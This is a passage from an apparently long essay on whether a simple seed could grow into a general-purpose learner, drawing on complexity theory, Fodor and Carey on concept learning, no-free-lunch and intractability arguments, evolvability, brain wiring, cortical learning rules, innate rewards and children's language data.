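The finished table takes up about 1.1 terabytes, at two bits per score. But if the random moves come from a fixed formula, anyone can recreate the table from the program and the number of games it played. Even 10^30 games takes only 100 bits to write down, so:

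K(table) ≤ 16,000 + 100 + O(1)

The program has gone from poor to perfect play, while K has risen by at most about two kilobytes. If someone had filled the table with coin tosses instead, K would be about nine trillion bits and the program would play badly. So ability can rise with almost no change in K, and a large K doesn't imply ability.

The bound applies to children too. For a child, p is roughly the genome, and e includes everything the child sees and hears and every chance event in the growth of the brain. Since e is so large, the bound easily allows for an adult's knowledge. A machine can also take in data from the world. At one megabyte a second, it would need about 13 minutes to receive as many bits as a human genome holds, though most of that data would probably be useless.

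### What a learner with limited computation can gain

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same puzzle about AlphaZero, which starts with simple rules and a simple learning algorithm but ends up with megabytes of chess strategy. The paper argues that measures like K give the wrong answer because they assume unlimited computation. The Connect Four table would be very useful to a real player, who doesn't have time to work it out from the 2,000-byte program, but it wouldn't help someone with unlimited time.

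They therefore define a measure for learners with limited time. Let X be the data and T the time allowed. Among the programs that run within T, the measure uses the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure such a learner can find. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

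Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rules from the same family as Hiesinger's Rule 110. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows of 64 squares, and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first:

| Rule | What it produces | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern | The network soon predicted it perfectly and gained little structure |
| 30 | Apparently random rows | The network made no progress |
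| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | The network kept improving and gained a lot of structure |

A very short program can therefore give a limited learner a lot to learn, though a similar program may give it nothing.

In another experiment with Rule 54, the researchers compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that could work through the rows in between. With little computation, direct prediction worked better. Those networks seemed to learn about shapes that move across the grid and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the simple rule. The direct networks had needed more knowledge because they didn't have enough computation to calculate the answer.

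A learner can also acquire a skill that the source of its data never used. In one experiment, researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, then hid part of the table from the network. The program that made the sequences just looked up each probability, but to predict them well, the network had to learn to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. This helps answer the objection that a system trained on human text can only match what people did to produce that text.

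Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner finds, whether or not that structure is useful for anything else. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity, and those networks were better at judging who was winning but no better at chess puzzles. The formal proofs also guarantee much less structure than the experiments suggest, and they depend on an unproved assumption from cryptography. Computation can give a learner abilities that weren't usable before, but someone still has to find a simple world that teaches general intelligence, since a program can play Connect Four perfectly without learning any physics.

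### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different kind of argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He thought that people have an inner language for thinking, and that no amount of learning can increase what it is able to express:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against examples.
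2. To form a hypothesis, a person must be able to express it in their inner language.
3. A correct hypothesis about a new concept has to express that concept, or something equivalent to it.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that they can't already express.

Suppose a child understands "and" and "not" but lacks the concept of "all". To learn what "all" means, the child would have to guess something like "this word applies when every one of them is the same", which requires already having that concept.

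Fodor allowed that people can combine concepts they already have, such as "striped" and "animal". But he thought few everyday concepts are combinations of simpler ones, because philosophers have had so little success in defining them. He therefore concluded that most must be innate, apparently including "carburettor". He thought children acquire these concepts when experience triggers them, which he didn't count as learning. So even if he was right, an engineer could build a machine whose concepts are triggered in the same way. His argument does count against a simple seed, because the seed would have to provide for every concept an adult might use.

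The best answer is that a system can be able to express an idea without having thought of it. Anyone who knows the alphabet has all the letters needed to write down a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, which takes only eight bits to specify, can carry out any computation if it has the right first row and enough time. So a very small seed could contain a language able to express every concept that a computer can represent. Fodor's conclusion would be true of that seed, but the seed would still have almost everything to learn.

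### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, thinks that children do acquire concepts they couldn't express before, and that numbers are the clearest case. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argued that babies start with two number systems. One gives a rough sense of large quantities and the other keeps track of up to three or four separate objects, so neither can represent exactly seven. In a 2002 study, Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser let babies aged 10 and 12 months watch crackers go into two containers. The babies tended to choose the container with more crackers when the numbers were one and two or two and three, but they chose at random between two and four, even though the difference was bigger.

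Researchers can follow the next stages by asking a child to hand over a certain number of toys. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" and so on, but hand over a random handful for any number. They learn what "one" means first, then "two" several months later, and then "three". At about three and a half, they suddenly seem to understand how counting gives the size of any set within their counting range. Carey explains this as a kind of bootstrapping:

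1. The child memorises the counting list as a meaningless rhyme.
2. The child learns the first few words separately, by matching them to small sets.
3. The child notices that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it.
4. The child assumes that this is true for the rest of the list.

The counting list acts as a placeholder. The child learns the order of its words before learning what they mean. This fits the finding that adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who had no counting list, had trouble with sets of more than three.

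Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the fourth step doesn't lead to the natural numbers. A child who knows the words up to "ten" could also conclude that the numbers then start again, so that "one" means 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the next word would still always mean one more. To rule this out, the child would have to know that numbers go on for ever without repeating, which is what Carey was trying to explain. The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied in 2008 that children could still learn the numbers this way if they start with a suitable system of representation. Any set of examples also fits strange conclusions, and a learner can manage by preferring simpler conclusions.

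Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reply into a working model in 2012. Their simulated learner starts with a few basic operations. It can recognise sets of one, two or three things, remove a thing from a set, and find the next word in the counting list. It can also build procedures that refer to themselves. It combines these operations into possible meanings for the number words and scores each combination h by Bayes' rule:

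P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)

The first factor on the right favours short procedures and penalises those that refer to themselves. The second favours procedures that fit the examples, in which small numbers are much more common, as they are in parents' speech. With few examples, the best procedure handles only "one". With more, the learner adds "two" and then "three". Eventually a separate rule for each number becomes too long, and a general procedure wins:

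- If the set has one thing in it, say "one".
- Otherwise, remove one thing, count the rest, and say the next word.

The learner therefore goes through roughly the same stages as children, including the sudden change at the end. It can also learn systems that start again after a certain number, but does so only when the examples support them.

Rips and colleagues replied in 2013 that the model supports Fodor, because it only recombines 15 operations that its designers chose. They added that its examples stop at ten, so what it learns is compatible with a number system that ends or starts over there. Both points are fair. The model doesn't show that learning can increase what a system can express, or that children start with these particular operations. But it does show how a learner that can't count can come to count reliably without gaining expressive power, which is the only kind of gain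 the middle claim requires.

### No free lunch

A learner that can express the right answer still needs a basis for choosing it over the others that fit. Hall's sceptics argued that any usable learner has an inductive bias, which limits what it can learn. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, give a precise version of this point by showing that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

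Suppose that three yes-or-no features determine whether a mushroom is poisonous. There are eight kinds of mushroom and 2^8, or 256, possible rules for which kinds are poisonous. A learner has been told whether seven of the kinds are poisonous and has to predict the eighth. Only two rules fit what it has been told, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right, however clever the learner is.

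This would apply to a child as much as to a machine, and children do learn. The theorem doesn't rule out their learning because the real world is not a random choice from all possible rules. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern. As Finzi and colleagues explain, fewer than one string in 2^c has a description at least c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one rule in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. An average over all rules therefore covers worlds that are nearly all noise, where evolution wouldn't work either. In our world, nearby points in a picture tend to look alike and similar plants tend to have similar effects, so a learner that expects such patterns will do better than one that doesn't.

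Hall mentioned Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which takes this preference for patterns as far as it can go. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The method will eventually find any regularity that a computer could describe. No computer can carry it out exactly, but programs can approximate it, and Hall saw no fixed level at which the approximations would have to stop improving. He called this only suggestive. Better approximations might take too much computation ever to run.

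The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well in every imaginable world, but a general-purpose learner doesn't have to do that. The seed must still contain a bias that suits the world, or at least one that helps the learner find a better bias. Evolution obtained such a bias by testing organisms in the world, and an engineer has to find one too. A system that rewrites its own learning machinery can judge a new bias only using its experience and the biases it already has.

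### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data, though possible in principle, would take far too long. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue less precisely in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general AI is mathematically impossible because no model can capture systems as complex as minds.

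Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be suitably human-like in that situation. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be suitable, a random choice is right 1% of the time, and A has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, but its chance of success can't shrink too fast either.

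According to the theorem, the problem is intractable even by this seemingly very low standard. If standard assumptions in computer science are true, the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which other work had already shown to be hard. Someone receives example inputs with yes-or-no answers and must decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one does: either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any source of examples, she could run it on these and see whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve a problem that is supposed to be hard, so no such method can exist.

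Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this works only if her method has to handle every source of examples that a computer can sample from quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to discuss examples of human behaviour, which are highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. A method could work well on human behaviour even if it fails on the artificial sources that make the general problem hard.

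To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then imply that no one can train a network to label the photographs, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to assuming that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification fits Guerzhoy's objection, because a learner with a suitable inductive bias makes such assumptions.

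Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow complicated procedures, including some designed to be unpredictable. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict such messages isn't interesting, and that it isn't clear people can carry out every possible procedure. He thinks a successful proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive biases. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning such behaviour is feasible.

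Children also learn how to behave from a limited number of examples, so if the theorem applied to every learner, it would wrongly rule out their learning too. A defender could answer that evolution shaped children's brains, and that it had billions of years and did not have to produce any particular result. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a learner with the right seed can avoid the difficulty, and the theorem doesn't settle how hard such a seed is to find. The theorem also concerns only the imitation of people, and a machine could become a general-purpose learner without being able to predict what a person would do.

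## Steps in the biological process that remain unexplained

No theorem establishes how hard it is to find a good seed, so this section examines how biology found one and how that seed works. Biologists understand some parts of this in detail and others hardly at all. An engineer would also have to solve some of the unexplained parts, but could avoid others by reaching the same result in a different way.

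### Why evolution didn't stall

When programmers imitate evolution on a computer, the results usually improve for a while and then stop getting more interesting. Life on Earth, by contrast, went from single cells to octopuses, oak trees and people. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought this needed less explanation than it seems to, because life started out about as simple as it could be, so random change had much more room to produce complex organisms than simpler ones. Most organisms are still single cells. But Gould's argument doesn't explain how random changes to something as complicated as a mammal so often leave it in working order, and occasionally improve it.

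Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful variation. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) traces it partly to robustness, meaning that most changes to an animal's DNA make little difference to the animal. This lets variants build up in a population without killing their bearers. Sex then mixes the variants into new combinations that natural selection can act on.

Another puzzle is that most genetic variants affect several traits at once, so improving one trait might be expected to damage others. Breeders can change one trait without changing the average of the others, because they end up selecting combinations of variants whose side effects cancel out. Mitchell and Cheney think this independence between traits evolves when conditions in the environment vary independently. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried something similar with simulated circuits, switching the goal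 every 20 generations between two tasks that combined the same two sub-calculations in different ways. The circuits evolved a separate part for each sub-calculation, and could then adapt to each switch within a few generations. Circuits that evolved towards a fixed goal usually lacked such separate parts.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his theory of learning, asked what natural selection can achieve in a realistic amount of time. In *Evolvability* (2009), he treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism meets each condition x with probability D(x). Its response r(x) is either +1 (act) or −1 (don't act), and the ideal response is f(x). Its performance is:

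Perf = Σ D(x) × f(x) × r(x)

Valiant's model of evolution scores each mutant by how many of its responses are ideal, with a score of 1 if all of them are and 0 if half are. In each generation, a limited number of mutants are tested under a limited number of conditions. A mutant that scores clearly better takes over, or if there is none, one that scores about as well. Valiant calls a type of ideal behaviour evolvable if this process gets close to it without the number of generations, mutants or tests growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Selection depends only on each mutant's overall score, not on which of its responses were wrong.

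Suppose that an organism can sense many signals, each present half the time, and that only A, B and C matter. The table compares two possible ideals as the organism's rule comes to include more of the right signals:

| Signals in the organism's rule | Correct if the ideal is to act when all three are present | Correct if the ideal is to act when an odd number are present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
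| A | 62.5% | 50% |
| A and B | 87.5% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

Selection can reach the first ideal one signal at a time. It can't reach the second this way, because an organism with two of the three signals right has no advantage over one with none right until the third is also right. If 50 signals out of 100 mattered, there would be about 10^29 sets of 50 to try. Valiant proved that rules of the first type are evolvable under these conditions and that rules of the second type are not.

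The theory makes the question precise, but nobody knows yet whether the steps towards a human brain were more like the first column or the second. The theory also assumes that the ideal response is fixed, while real organisms keep changing which responses work well for other organisms.

Mitchell and Cheney also point out that in artificial evolution, researchers usually decide by hand how a genome will turn into a body before starting the search, whereas in nature that process evolved too.

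This matters to someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce a learner, though someone who designs one directly can ignore it. It also matters for the strong claim, because a system that rewrites its own learning machinery needs machinery in which some small changes help and most do no harm. Ordinary program code isn't like that, since one wrong character can stop it from running. A system that understood its own code could avoid most of the bad changes, but it would already have to be fairly intelligent.

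### How a genome directs the wiring of a brain

Biologists know many of the signals that guide growing nerve fibres. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their old targets, and the newts behaved as if the world were upside down. Sperry concluded that the fibres follow chemical labels, because connections chosen for their usefulness would have corrected the inverted vision. Later researchers found such labels, including proteins called ephrins. The concentration of ephrins changes gradually across the brain area that receives the fibres, and fibres from different parts of the eye respond to them differently. A few such gradients can help roughly a million fibres in the human optic nerve find their places, so this guidance requires very little genetic information.

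Nobody can predict the brain that a genome will produce, even for *C. elegans*, although biologists have both its full genome and its wiring diagram.

Mitchell and Cheney think part of the problem is that people compare the genome to the wrong things. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA corresponds to a nose. Comparing the genome to a computer program implies that orderly instructions fix every detail, yet genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions still turn out different. A recipe is closer, because a cook doesn't have to write down the chemistry of baking, but the comparison is too vague to use in calculations.

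They propose instead that the genome encodes a generative model, which is a compressed description of a type of thing together with a way to produce new examples. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. In one trained on pictures of horses, the encoder compresses each picture into a short set of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns those numbers back into a picture. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Usually no single latent variable represents the tail or the mane. Given new, randomly chosen values for these variables, the decoder can produce a picture of a horse that was not in the training data.

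In the biological version, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. DNA directly specifies how strongly various molecules stick to each other. This affects which proteins attach near which genes, and so how active each gene is. Since many genes encode proteins that control other genes, they form a network with stronger and weaker connections, rather like a neural network. The network tends to settle into one of several stable patterns of activity, each of which produces a different type of cell.

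In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington drew a similar picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape whose valleys lead to different fates. Ropes attached to pegs underneath pull the surface into shape. The pegs represent genes, and each one pulls on several places at once. This fits the later finding that most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect. The picture also allows for chance, since a small nudge near the top can send the ball into a different valley.

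Mitchell and Cheney say that the comparison has limits. An embryo builds its decoder as it develops, with each new type of cell reading the genome in its own way, whereas an artificial decoder is finished before anyone uses it. Their open questions include what the latent variables are, how evolution finds the ones to change, and how much physics contributes on its own, which together cover most of what an engineer would want to know. The proposal also concerns the form of the whole body, and nobody has yet used it to predict the wiring of even a small brain.

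An engineer can probably skip this step, because a program can set a network's connections directly. But if Hiesinger is right that a human-like mind has to grow, the engineer would need a growth process, though not necessarily the one in embryos.

### What learning rule the cortex uses

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of rapid stimulation could strengthen connections in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. In the 1990s other researchers found that timing matters. Many synapses get stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. These rules depend only on activity at the synapse itself.

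Neuroscientists have not explained how changes to individual synapses add up to a useful skill. If a tennis player serves into the net, some of the trillions of synapses in their brain should change, but a single synapse receives no information about where the ball went. The brain could broadcast one signal meaning "that was bad", but learning from this alone would be extremely slow because the signal doesn't indicate which synapses were responsible.

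Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. It starts at the output and works backwards. The share of the blame δ for neuron j is:

δ_j = g′(a_j) × Σ_k w_kj × δ_k

δ_k is the blame already calculated for a neuron k that receives signals from j, and w_kj is the strength of the connection from j to k. g′(a_j) measures how much j's output would change if its input changed slightly. Each connection into j changes in proportion to δ_j and to the signal it was carrying, in the direction that reduces the error.

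Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to learn by backpropagation. The error signal would have to travel backwards through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but nerve fibres normally carry signals one way, and a separate return path would have no obvious way to match the forward connections' strengths.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the match may not be necessary. They replaced the w_kj in the backward calculation with fixed random numbers, and the network still learned, because its forward connections gradually adjusted to the random ones. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and others found that this method and several related ones did much worse than backpropagation at classifying ImageNet photographs.

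The brain may also learn by a better method than backpropagation. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it can't hear the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that the two expectations share, so the bear would also expect less smell, even though the smell hasn't changed. In their alternative, the neurons first settle into the pattern of activity that would fit the new experience, and the connections then change to match that pattern, which preserves the bear's expectation of smelling salmon.

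There is some direct evidence that individual neurons get their own error signals. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues described mice that learned to control a picture on a screen by making one group of neurons more active and another less active. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed between the two groups, as expected if each neuron receives information about how its own activity should change. This rules out a single broadcast signal as the full explanation in that task, but several theories predict a difference like this.

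Marblestone told Patel that the cortex's learning rule is hard to identify because nobody knows what the cortex optimizes either. One possibility he mentioned is that each area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model mainly learns to predict the next piece of text, which is only one of those predictions. He thought the brain might learn to make all these predictions with "crappy versions of backprop" or with an entirely different method.

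Engineers don't need the brain's learning rule to train a network, since backpropagation already works. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that modern AI has largely mastered learning rules. But if the cortex learns from fewer examples because it has a better rule, networks trained with backpropagation will need some other way to learn from as few.

### How innate rewards attach to concepts the genome can't name

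Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he found it mysterious how evolution gave people social desires, and that he was "unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done." A genome could make a smell rewarding by connecting the neurons that detect it to neurons that signal reward. But people have no sensor for being respected, so the brain has to work that out from a lot of information. A person may also care about the opinion of a scientist or a podcast audience, which no ancestor ever encountered.

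He had considered the idea that evolution marks a fixed location in the brain and makes activity there rewarding. He rejected it because some children who have half of their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the part of the cortex that normally handles vision.

When Marblestone appeared on the podcast, he told Patel that Byrnes had an answer. Byrnes gives a detailed version of it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that began as an online post. He proposes that the brain contains Thought Assessors, small circuits that each learn to predict one innate reaction. There might be hundreds or thousands of them. In Marblestone's spider example, which came up earlier as a case of innate knowledge shaping learning, the process would go like this:

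1. The brainstem's innate detector for scuttling things fires, and the person flinches.
2. A Thought Assessor for flinching receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Some of them have come to represent spiders, though the genome couldn't have specified which.
3. Whenever the person flinches, the Thought Assessor strengthens its connections from the neurons that were active just beforehand. Connections that don't help it predict flinching get weaker.
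4. The person learns the word "spider", so hearing it activates the same neurons in the cortex.
5. The Thought Assessor now responds to the word alone, and its output can set off the reaction in the brainstem.

The simplest learning rule that would do this is:

Δw_i = η × (s − y) × x_i

Here x_i is the activity of neuron i in the cortex, w_i is the strength of its connection to the Thought Assessor, and y is the prediction. The signal s is 1 if the person flinches and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.5 and a single "spider" neuron is active each time, the strength of its connection rises from 0 to 0.5 after one flinch, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The genome has to provide the detector, the flinch and the place where the prediction arrives, but it doesn't have to specify which neuron means "spider".

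This rule can also produce wrong associations. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the rule would connect Taylor Swift with flinching. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that the brainstem also forces the person's attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and that the circuit learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. In the formula, η would be zero the rest of the time.

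Byrnes thinks social feelings develop in a similar way. Innate detectors respond to faces and voices, and a Thought Assessor learns to signal when the person is thinking about someone, even if nobody is there. This signal might briefly disconnect the cortex's representation of feelings from the person's own body. Any feeling represented at that moment would then probably be the other person's, and the brainstem could react to it with sympathy or spite. The wish for admiration could come from the same circuit, because it means wanting someone to feel pleasure when they think about you.

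All of this is hypothesis, though some parts are better supported than others. Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the predictors as rock-solid, feels fairly good about the role of attention, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. Nobody has found the circuit that connects the idea of a spider to a shudder, or the idea of an annoyed colleague to shame. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that testing the details would probably take years and large brain-mapping projects.

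His best evidence that rewards can depend on learned concepts comes from songbirds. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until its own matches. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues played a distorting sound over one syllable of finches' songs about half the time. Certain dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, fired less after the distorted syllable and more when it came out normally. According to Asterisk, these signals also change when the bird sings to a possible mate instead of practising alone. The genome can't contain a particular adult's song, so the reward must depend on something the bird has learned. This supports the idea that learned standards can influence innate rewards, but it doesn't show that the bird uses a Thought Assessor to do this.

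Fruit flies offer weaker support. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their main learning centre. We would expect this if a brain trains many separate predictors, but it is also compatible with other theories.

In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman also built a working computer model of a related process. Their program started with a built-in cue for detecting when one thing makes another move. It used this cue to learn what hands look like, then used hands to learn where people are looking, since people usually look at what they pick up. So a simple built-in cue can lead a program to a concept that nobody defined for it.

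Engineers can often train a network to recognise what they want from thousands of examples labelled by people, an easier method that wasn't available to evolution. Something like Thought Assessors would matter more in a machine that had to develop with little human help, because its built-in rewards would have to keep working as it formed concepts its makers hadn't foreseen.

### How children learn from so little data

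Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated from recordings in 2017 that American children hear about 12,300 words a day from adults around them. That is 4.5 million words a year, or about 58 million by the age of 13. Some children learn to talk with far less speech addressed to them. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found that people spent less than a minute per hour talking to children under four.

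Language models need much more language than a child does. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. That is about 270,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13, even if the child hears 100 million.

The gap between a child's data and a language model's is smaller if one counts everything the child takes in. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That is around 115 terabytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next. And children born blind learn to speak well, so sight can't be what makes language learnable from so few words.

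Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to test how much language models can learn from a small amount of text. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, including a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. In one test, a model has to choose between sentences such as "the dogs sleep" and "the dogs sleeps". According to the organisers, the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to improve learning by presenting easier material first, as people often imagine parents do, made little difference.

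So a network can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But these tests measure only part of what a child can do with language, and the models read the same text many times. In the 2024 competition, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better. In 2025 they limited teams to ten passes through the data. Even that is more repetition than children get, though children may replay some of their experience in memory.

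Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings from a camera that a boy in Australia wore on his head for some of the time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of his waking life in that period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned which words tended to go with which images. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the correct picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%.

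This shows that a general learner with few built-in assumptions about language can use a small part of one child's experience to connect some common nouns to the things they name. However, people had already separated the speech into written words for it, and it didn't learn to talk. Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues trained networks on BabyView, a larger collection of such recordings. The networks improved with more footage but learned less than they did from curated data, especially about vision.

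Proposed explanations for the remaining gap include better innate biases, a better learning rule, and children's ability to choose what to look at and ask about. The first has some experimental support. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on many simple artificial languages to give it a bias toward languages of that type. It could then learn a new one from a few examples, which an ordinary network couldn't do. Sutskever told Patel that a lot depends on understanding why people generalise so much more reliably than machines, and that nobody can explain it yet.

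A company can avoid the problem where there is enough text, or where a computer can generate practice and check the results, but not for a skill with few recorded examples and no quick way to check an answer. The middle claim requires a general-purpose learner, which would have to learn some skills of that kind.

### What changed between other apes and humans

About 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the method behind these figures, argues that these are the numbers expected of a primate brain scaled up to human size, and that nothing fundamentally new therefore had to evolve.

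Geneticists have found some of the changes that made the human cortex larger. One produced ARHGAP11B, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees don't. It makes certain cells in the developing cortex divide more. In 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been more intelligent.

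Brain size alone can't explain human general intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, though only 5.6 billion are in its cortex. By one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human, but pilot whales have not developed science. Perhaps their neurons connect in less useful ways, or perhaps an animal without hands or fire has little use for more intelligence.

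Other researchers look for a specific new ability. Johan Lind and colleagues suggest that it is an accurate memory for the order of events, which people need for sentences, plans and recipes. In their 2023 experiment, people quickly learned to distinguish between different orders of two coloured squares, while bonobos failed to learn this. Only a few bonobos took part. The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose that the new ability was to combine two ideas into a unit that can itself be combined again. But in 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos also combine calls, sometimes so that one call changes the meaning of another. These combinations are far simpler than grammar, but they make it less likely that language appeared suddenly from nothing.

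A small difference between individuals could also have had large effects through cumulative culture. In Henrich's example, an invention spreads if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person, and otherwise keeps dying out. Early humans might have passed this threshold by being only slightly better at copying than other apes. The human brain could then have kept evolving to make better use of what there was to learn.

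These explanations have different implications for an engineer. If the change was mostly an increase in size, someone who had built a machine that learned as well as a chimpanzee could hope to get the rest by making it bigger. If it depended on a specific mechanism, they would have to discover that mechanism. If it was mostly culture, they could give the machine access to ours. They also don't have to reproduce a chimpanzee's abilities first, since language models learned to write essays without learning to crack nuts.

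### Whether an existence proof needs an explanation

An existence proof doesn't normally need an explanation, so the many unexplained steps don't by themselves make it too early to use human beings as evidence about machines. Someone who watches a bird fly knows that something heavier than air can fly, even if they don't understand aerodynamics. In the same way, anyone who has met an adult knows that a physical system can grow from a single cell into a general-purpose learner.

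A bird has feathers, hollow bones and a beak, and it flaps, but watching it fly doesn't show which of these features matter for flight. Many early inventors copied the flapping and failed to fly. In 1799 George Cayley sketched a machine with a fixed wing to hold it up and separate paddles to push it forward. Aeroplanes kept the fixed wing and replaced the paddles with propellers or jets.

The bird also doesn't show that a larger machine could fly. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb used this point against aeroplanes. If you double every length of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. It therefore needs roughly 11 times the power (8 × 1.4), but a bird twice as long has only about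 eight times as much muscle.

This is one reason why the heaviest flying birds weigh only about 20 kilograms. Newcomb was right that size is a problem but wrong about aeroplanes, because petrol engines soon gave much more power for their weight than muscles do. People had to understand lift, drag and power to know which of birds' limits would apply to a machine, because looking at birds could not have settled it.

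Humans prove that something made of cells can become a general-purpose learner after growing in a womb and living among people. To conclude that a machine could do the same, someone has to show that the differences between the two don't matter. One way is to explain how human learning works. Another is to simulate the whole process, including the chemistry, which would need no theory of intelligence as long as physics is computable. So the conclusion that artificial bootstrapping is possible in principle can hold without an explanation of human learning, but an engineer who can't simulate an embryo will need at least part of one.

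Human intelligence also doesn't show that copies of an AI could merge what they learn. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a machine could learn as well as a person and also merge what its copies had learned in different jobs. He thought this should be physically possible because "Humans are possible, digital computers are possible", and one only had to combine them. But no example of the combination exists, and the existence of humans and computers doesn't show that it is possible. Whether two copies of a human-like learner could merge what they know depends on how such a learner stores it, and nobody has worked out how the cortex stores what it learns.

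## What artificial systems have achieved from simple starting points

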